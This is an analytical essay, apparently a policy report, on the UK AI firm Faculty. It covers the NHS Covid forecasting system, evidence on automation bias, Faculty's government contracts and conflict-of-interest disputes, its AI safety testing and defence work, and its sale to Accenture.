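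The closest comparison is the study by Meakin and colleagues, who used public data to forecast admissions at up to 129 trusts each week from October 2020 to April 2021. Their most reliable method averaged three fairly simple models. Two weeks ahead, its error was 24% lower than that of assuming admissions would stay at their latest level, on a score that also penalises ranges for being too wide or missing the outcome. Its 90% ranges contained the true figure only 76% of the time. One of the three models did worse than the no-change assumption at two weeks because it depended on forecasts of future cases. Cases run only four to seven days ahead of admissions, so forecasting admissions further ahead requires forecasting cases too. The results suggest that useful forecasts for individual trusts were possible, but that three weeks was an ambitious horizon.

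Warner and Faculty both see it as a strength that the EWS kept forecasting after the SPI-M modellers stopped. Faculty says SPI-M stopped because the uncertainties had grown too large. Carrying on was a strength if the ranges in the EWS's forecasts widened enough to cover what happened, because managers then had something useful that SPI-M could not give them. With narrow ranges, managers would have been better off with no forecast.

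Warner regretted the closure of the EWS, but the NHS continued forecasting after it. NHS England's *Accident and emergency admissions forecasting tool FDP product privacy notice* describes a tool that forecasts one to three weeks ahead and lets users check how accurate its recent forecasts were. Faculty had also built an A&E forecasting tool, but it is unclear whether the NHS England tool is based on it. NHS England's *AI tool improving outcomes for patients by forecasting A&E admissions* describes the NHS England tool as about twice as accurate as a baseline model and available to 123 trusts. Digital Health's *NHS hospitals using FDP AI tool to predict A&E demand* later reported 170 active users a month across 50 organisations, so evidently many of the trusts with access were not using it.

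### Do people catch the mistakes?

The EWS left decisions to people, but people who use such a tool every day may start accepting its recommendations without checking them enough, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when correcting took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. NHS directors in January 2021 had very little time and, if the testimonials are right, thought well of the EWS.

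Doctors in a more realistic test did fairly well. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a nurse and a screen of drug recommendations. Each doctor saw six patients, and for two of them the recommended dose was dangerous. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting the times they asked for a senior opinion. They also said they would stop 29% of the safe ones, so about four in ten of the recommendations they rejected were safe. The unsafe doses were extreme and the doctors were under no time pressure, so the errors were probably easier to catch than they would be on a busy ward.

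The eye-tracking results, from half of the doctors, are less encouraging for Faculty's design. The doctors looked longer at the screen when the advice was unsafe, but they gave the explanations no more attention and did not go back to the patient's chart to find out what was wrong. They seem to have recognised a bad dose from their own training. An NHS manager has no comparable instinct for how many patients will arrive in Leicester on a given day two weeks ahead, so she has to depend more on the system's explanation and track record.

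Training may not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group working without AI, so it measures the harm done by wrong advice but doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better without it.

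The best evidence for Faculty's approach comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in an American county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child going into foster care. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children in that group, though the teams investigated no more families overall. The score seems to have freed the workers to think about details the algorithm lacked, such as a recent change in the household, and they did not simply follow it. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have alone.

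In this arrangement, as in the daily NHS meetings, a group discussed a prediction alongside other information and was free to ignore it. The similarity makes it plausible that the EWS improved decisions, though a trial in one county cannot establish that for a national emergency. It also suggests that the meetings mattered more than the explanations, and a hospital can easily stop holding meetings when the crisis passes and staff return to their normal jobs.

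A small, steady bias is hard to spot, even in a good meeting, because each recommendation can look reasonable. The European Commission (2025) studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals overseeing hiring and lending decisions, and found they were just as likely to follow AI advice whether or not its designers had programmed it to be fair. The equivalent for the EWS would be forecasts that ran 10% too low for one kind of hospital. The system's display of past forecasts could reveal that if someone compared many trusts over many weeks.

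### Who answers for a wrong forecast

Faculty says that people make the big decisions and are accountable for the outcomes. Suppose an NHS director approves flying a patient out of London because the EWS forecasts spare beds further north. The Covid wave then arrives there early, and the patient gets worse care than he would have had in London. The director is accountable for the transfer, but she did not choose the model and could not have reproduced the forecast herself. The forecast may even have been wrong because a third hospital sent in its figures late.

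A wrong forecast does not prove that anyone made a mistake. Even if a model's 90% ranges were perfectly calibrated, the outcome would fall outside them at about 14 of the 137 trusts on an average day. It is fairer to ask whether the director had good reason to doubt the forecast when she used it. An investigator could use the EWS's record of old forecasts to see what had been on her screen, but would also need to know what else she had considered and whether anyone at the meeting had objected. Faculty does not say whether the NHS kept notes of that kind. Whether Faculty shared responsibility for a bad forecast would depend largely on its contract.

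## Faculty's government contracts and the dispute over accountability

The terms of Faculty's contracts and officials' reasons for choosing the company are only partly public. By January 2025 Faculty had won government work worth at least £26.6 million, according to Rainbow Radio's *British AI startup with government ties is developing tech for military drones* (2025), a reprint of a Guardian article. The state is an important customer but probably not the main one, since that total covers several years and Faculty's sales were £32 million in the year to March 2024 alone. Warner told the Telegraph in 2020 that about 80% of Faculty's business was private.

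Warner says scrutiny is essential but must separate fact from opinion. He has a point, because coverage of Faculty has often mixed the two. But critics can't separate the two without the missing facts, many of which Faculty and its clients hold.

### Cummings, Agnew and the suspicion of favours

Faculty's link to Dominic Cummings goes back to the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Cummings ran Vote Leave, the official campaign for leaving, and hired the company, then called ASI, for data science and machine learning. Ben Warner did the work, for which Vote Leave paid £114,000. Cummings's private consultancy, Dynamic Maps, paid Faculty nearly £260,000 in 2018 and 2019, according to *The Guardian's investment arm profits from controversial Dominic Cummings-linked data firm* (Armitage, 2020). Neither side would explain what the money was for, according to *Government paid Vote Leave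 AI firm to analyse UK citizens’ tweets* (Owl), a blogger's copy of a Guardian story from August 2020. Faculty says it no longer takes political work.

Private clients are normally entitled to confidentiality, but Cummings, a recent customer of Faculty, had been the Prime Minister's chief adviser since July 2019 when the company won its pandemic contracts. An ordinary explanation for the payments would help the company a lot.

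Theodore Agnew, the Cabinet Office minister who oversaw the Government Digital Service, owned £90,000 of Faculty's shares. In June 2020, Kavanagh reported in *AI firm that worked with Vote Leave awarded contract* that Agnew had not sold them despite calls to do so. In September he put them in a blind trust, which gave a trustee control of the shares but left Agnew entitled to the returns. Such a trust works well for a broad portfolio, because after a few trades the owner no longer knows what he owns. But Agnew's was a single known holding, so he could reasonably assume that he still gained when Faculty did, at least until he heard that the trustee had sold the shares.

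The Guardian also reported that a Faculty executive sat on the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, when the centre hired Faculty. The company said he had recused himself from the decision.

Critics suspect that Faculty got government work through personal connections. Jolly (2025), in *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech*, writes that Cummings "gave government work to Faculty during the pandemic". Warner denies any preferential treatment, and Faculty says it won its contracts through open and proper procurement. The NHSX contract supports them, because Faculty won it in open competition and signed it before Warner began working on Covid-19. In March, however, the NHS expanded that contract to cover the Covid-19 Data Store. Rival firms had bid to help the NHS build its AI skills, but nobody had invited them to bid for a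 national pandemic database. The NHS probably expanded the contract because the work was urgent and a supplier already under contract could start at once.

The best independent evidence comes from the *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament. The office examined 20 contracts that it had picked because they looked risky, including three of Faculty's. The auditors found that ministers with potential conflicts had properly declared their interests, and found no evidence that those ministers took part in procurement decisions or managed the contracts. This counts in favour of Faculty and Agnew, but it does not settle the questions about Cummings, who was an adviser and not a minister.

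The National Audit Office said in its press notice that officials kept no record of having considered conflicts of interest for two of the three Faculty contracts, and did not record why they chose the supplier for one of the three. An auditor who finds no sign of interference can be less confident that there was none when the records are incomplete. The official codes were also little help, because they explained how to manage a minister's interests within one department but not when his responsibilities ran across government, as Agnew's did.

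The payments, the shares and the gaps in the records are established, but no public evidence proves the allegation of favouritism. If Faculty won its work fairly, the officials who kept poor records did the company a disservice, because a page of notes for each contract could have dispelled much of the suspicion.

The Guardian, Faculty's most persistent critic, also had a conflict of interest. In 2019, GMG Ventures, a fund whose only investor is the newspaper's owner, the Scott Trust, put £1.3 million into Faculty. If the investment influenced the paper's coverage, it probably made it kinder. The Guardian disclosed the stake at the end of its critical stories, so readers could take it into account. Officials could have dealt with their own potential conflicts just as easily.

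### Tweets, redactions and NHS data

In spring 2020 the housing ministry hired Faculty for £400,000 to help with its response to Covid-19. The contract was a direct award, meaning there were no competing bids. Privacy International's *Faculty wins £400,000 UK government contract to analyse social media data* notes that the government had waived its normal competition requirements for speed. The campaign group also points to Agnew's shareholding and lists utility bills and credit ratings among the data Faculty would analyse.

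Direct awards were common at the time. Emergency rules allowed them where the need was urgent and unforeseeable. By the end of July 2020, the government had signed new pandemic contracts worth £17.3 billion. It awarded £10.5 billion of that without competition and only about £0.2 billion through competitive bidding. Most of the rest came through framework agreements, under which suppliers had competed earlier for a place on an approved list. Faculty's contract was also awarded directly and was tiny by comparison.

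The ministry's secrecy is harder to defend. It published the contract with key passages about the work blacked out, so reporters had to guess what Faculty might be doing with people's bills and credit scores. After questions in the House of Lords, it released the full text, which described "topic analysis of social media to understand public perception" and emerging concerns about the crisis. Topic analysis software groups posts that use similar words. For example, if hundreds of people in Hull started complaining about missing food parcels, an official would see the new cluster and could call the council without knowing who had written the posts.

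The campaign group Big Brother Watch discovered the new version. Its director, Silkie Carlo, called the work "effectively AI-powered mass political surveillance" and said the government had done it very secretively. A Faculty spokesperson declined to comment on the criticism but said the company had analysed public posts containing words such as "coronavirus". The spokesperson said Faculty had removed usernames and profiles as it collected the posts, so nobody could use the data to profile a person or group. The ministry said the service was of a high standard and good value.

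Carlo was right about the secrecy, but "political surveillance" seems too strong, because nothing public shows that the ministry followed individuals or looked for opponents. Faculty's word "impossible" is also too strong, because anyone with the exact words of a public post can often find its author by searching for them, even with the username removed. Carlo also made the more practical objection that Twitter users do not represent the public. An 85-year-old isolating without a smartphone may badly need a food parcel but will not tweet about it. The contract expired in July 2020, and Carlo said that nobody outside government knew what effect the work had.

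Health data was a larger concern. Cori Crider, director of the technology campaign group Foxglove, said in June 2020 that the group had seen neither Faculty's contracts nor its data-sharing agreements. "We don't know what they're permitted to do with the data," she said. Foxglove and the news site openDemocracy threatened legal action, and within days the government released the Data Store contracts. Foxglove objected that the original terms gave Faculty intellectual property rights in what it built. Faculty says the NHS rewrote the clause at the company's request.

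This clause mattered because a forecasting model trained on admissions to every NHS trust could be valuable to private hospital groups or foreign health services. If the supplier owns the model, it benefits from NHS patients' data as well as receiving its fee. Faculty's clients typically own the models it builds for them, though it keeps the right to reuse some of its algorithms and code libraries. That seems a sensible division, and if Faculty did ask for the change, it deserves credit. But the public learned about the clause only because campaigners forced the release of the contracts.

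### Testing AI while selling it

By 2025 the critics were also complaining that Faculty was doing several incompatible jobs for the state. The government had set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI. Faculty tested models for the institute, which also hired it in November 2024 to survey how people use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for crime and other harmful purposes. Meanwhile, Faculty sold AI services to government departments and businesses, and resold other companies' models, notably OpenAI's.

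Natalie Bennett, a Green Party member of the House of Lords, called this a serious concern and said that Faculty was "doing both roles at the same time", those of gamekeeper and poacher. The government had already addressed the point, saying that "crucially, they are not conflicted through the development of their own model." Faculty replied that it had worked on AI safety for a decade and that governments and model developers trusted it because of its expertise.

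The government's answer covers the most obvious conflict of interest, since Faculty had no model of its own to protect. But Faculty resold OpenAI's models, which gave it some reason to want them to do well in safety tests and to avoid annoying OpenAI. Faculty tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release but did not give details of which companies' models it had tested, so outsiders cannot tell how often it was judging a product it also sold.

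Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, said that Faculty had questions to answer about how it avoided using what it learned at the institute in its other business. A firm that has spent months studying how criminals get round a chatbot's safeguards knows things that a bank would pay for. Faculty's reply about its experience does not address this, because that experience creates the problem. The technology department declined to discuss individual contracts.

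None of this shows that Faculty slanted a result. Few people can test these models well, and many of those people work with the companies that make the models, so a rule against all such ties might leave the institute with nobody to hire. But the institute could publish a list of the models each contractor has tested alongside the models that contractor sells.

Faculty's drone work is more relevant to Warner's promise that people will stay in control. The British company Hadean announced that it was working with Faculty on identifying subjects, tracking moving objects and "exploring autonomous swarming". The Guardian understood that this work did not include weapons targeting. Faculty would not tell the paper whether it worked on drones that could use lethal force, citing confidentiality agreements. It said it had "rigorous ethical policies and internal processes" and followed the Ministry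 of Defence's guidelines on AI.

Andrew van der Lem, who led Faculty's defence team, gave a fuller account in *Faculty AI’s defence chief on the promise and perils of military tech* (Coulter, 2025). His unit had grown from nothing to about 70 people in four years. Employees could opt out, and dozens did. Faculty worked only with countries allied to Britain. He said many people had treated the Guardian's story as an advert for the company. He also described using language models to help officers weigh their options, with questions such as "How might local farmers react to a tank moving through their fields?"

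In that use, AI supports an officer's decision, and the officer can ignore a bad answer. A drone swarm is harder to oversee, because one operator cannot follow the reasons for every movement of 50 drones, and if they were armed she might have only seconds to object. Warner's principle could still be met if a person had to approve each use of force. But the public cannot check whether Faculty's contracts require that, so it has to trust the company to follow the principle in its defence work.

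Faculty has also had a member of staff embedded in the technology department, which writes AI policy, according to openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*. The article reported that such placements had raised fears that the government was "outsourcing" its AI policy. The Tony Blair Institute, which wrote the 2024 report on AI in government with Faculty, had sent senior staff there too. Such placements are defensible when the civil service cannot fill half its advertised digital posts, because the department gets a specialist quickly, and she may well give honest advice. But if she helps decide what departments should look for in an AI supplier, her employer's rivals will reasonably wonder whether the criteria favour her employer.

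### What the sale to Accenture changes

In January 2026 Accenture agreed to buy Faculty. Bloomberg Law's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) reported that the companies did not disclose the terms. The Financial Times put the price at about $1 billion. A 2019 funding round had reportedly valued Faculty at £80 million.

A department depends on a supplier when it cannot run, change or replace a system without that supplier's help. Faculty's sale to Accenture did not create this problem, and may have eased it by reducing the risk that the supplier fails halfway through a contract. Faculty was a small company that lost £4.4 million in the year to March 2024, and Accenture is much less likely to fail. The same engineers can also continue the work.

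The sale reduces the state's choice. A department that disliked Accenture's proposal for an AI project could once have asked Faculty for a rival one, but now both would come from the same group. The sale also moves decisions about prices and priorities to a multinational that has thousands of clients besides the British government. Van der Lem had told Coulter in March 2025 that it was "really important for the UK and Europe to have sovereignty in defence", and that a country must protect its supply chain. Ten months later his company agreed to the sale, which is hard to reconcile with that advice.

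The sale of Faculty does the most damage to Warner's case for "trusted relationships" with suppliers. A year earlier, Sanchez-Graells had warned that Britain was relying on technology companies' "self-restraint and responsibility". Officials who trusted Faculty were trusting Warner and a few colleagues they had worked with in a crisis, and a new owner takes over the contract without having earned that trust. If Faculty volunteered to give up rights in the Data Store work, that was to its credit, but the NHS is protected from a less generous owner only because the change was put in writing. Warner could fairly answer that the state still needs the best technology, wherever it comes from. In that case, officials should make sure before they sign that their own staff or another supplier could take over the system. The NHS kept forecasting admissions after the EWS closed, so this kind of dependence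 can be avoided.

The business ties of Faculty's new owner, Accenture, have also complicated Faculty's work as a tester. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic chose Accenture to place evaluators inside it, with access comparable to an employee's. Faculty will lead the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Evaluators will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it. It pays Accenture directly, though it would prefer pooled or government funding. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).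 Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its models. On the day of the September announcement, more than 100 researchers and others published the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), under which evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the companies they check. Accenture does not appear to meet that condition. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it could meet this test while still selling a great deal of Claude. Anthropic has since given similar access to METR, a nonprofit that will publish its assessments. Evaluators' freedom to publish is also in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent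 reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators release.
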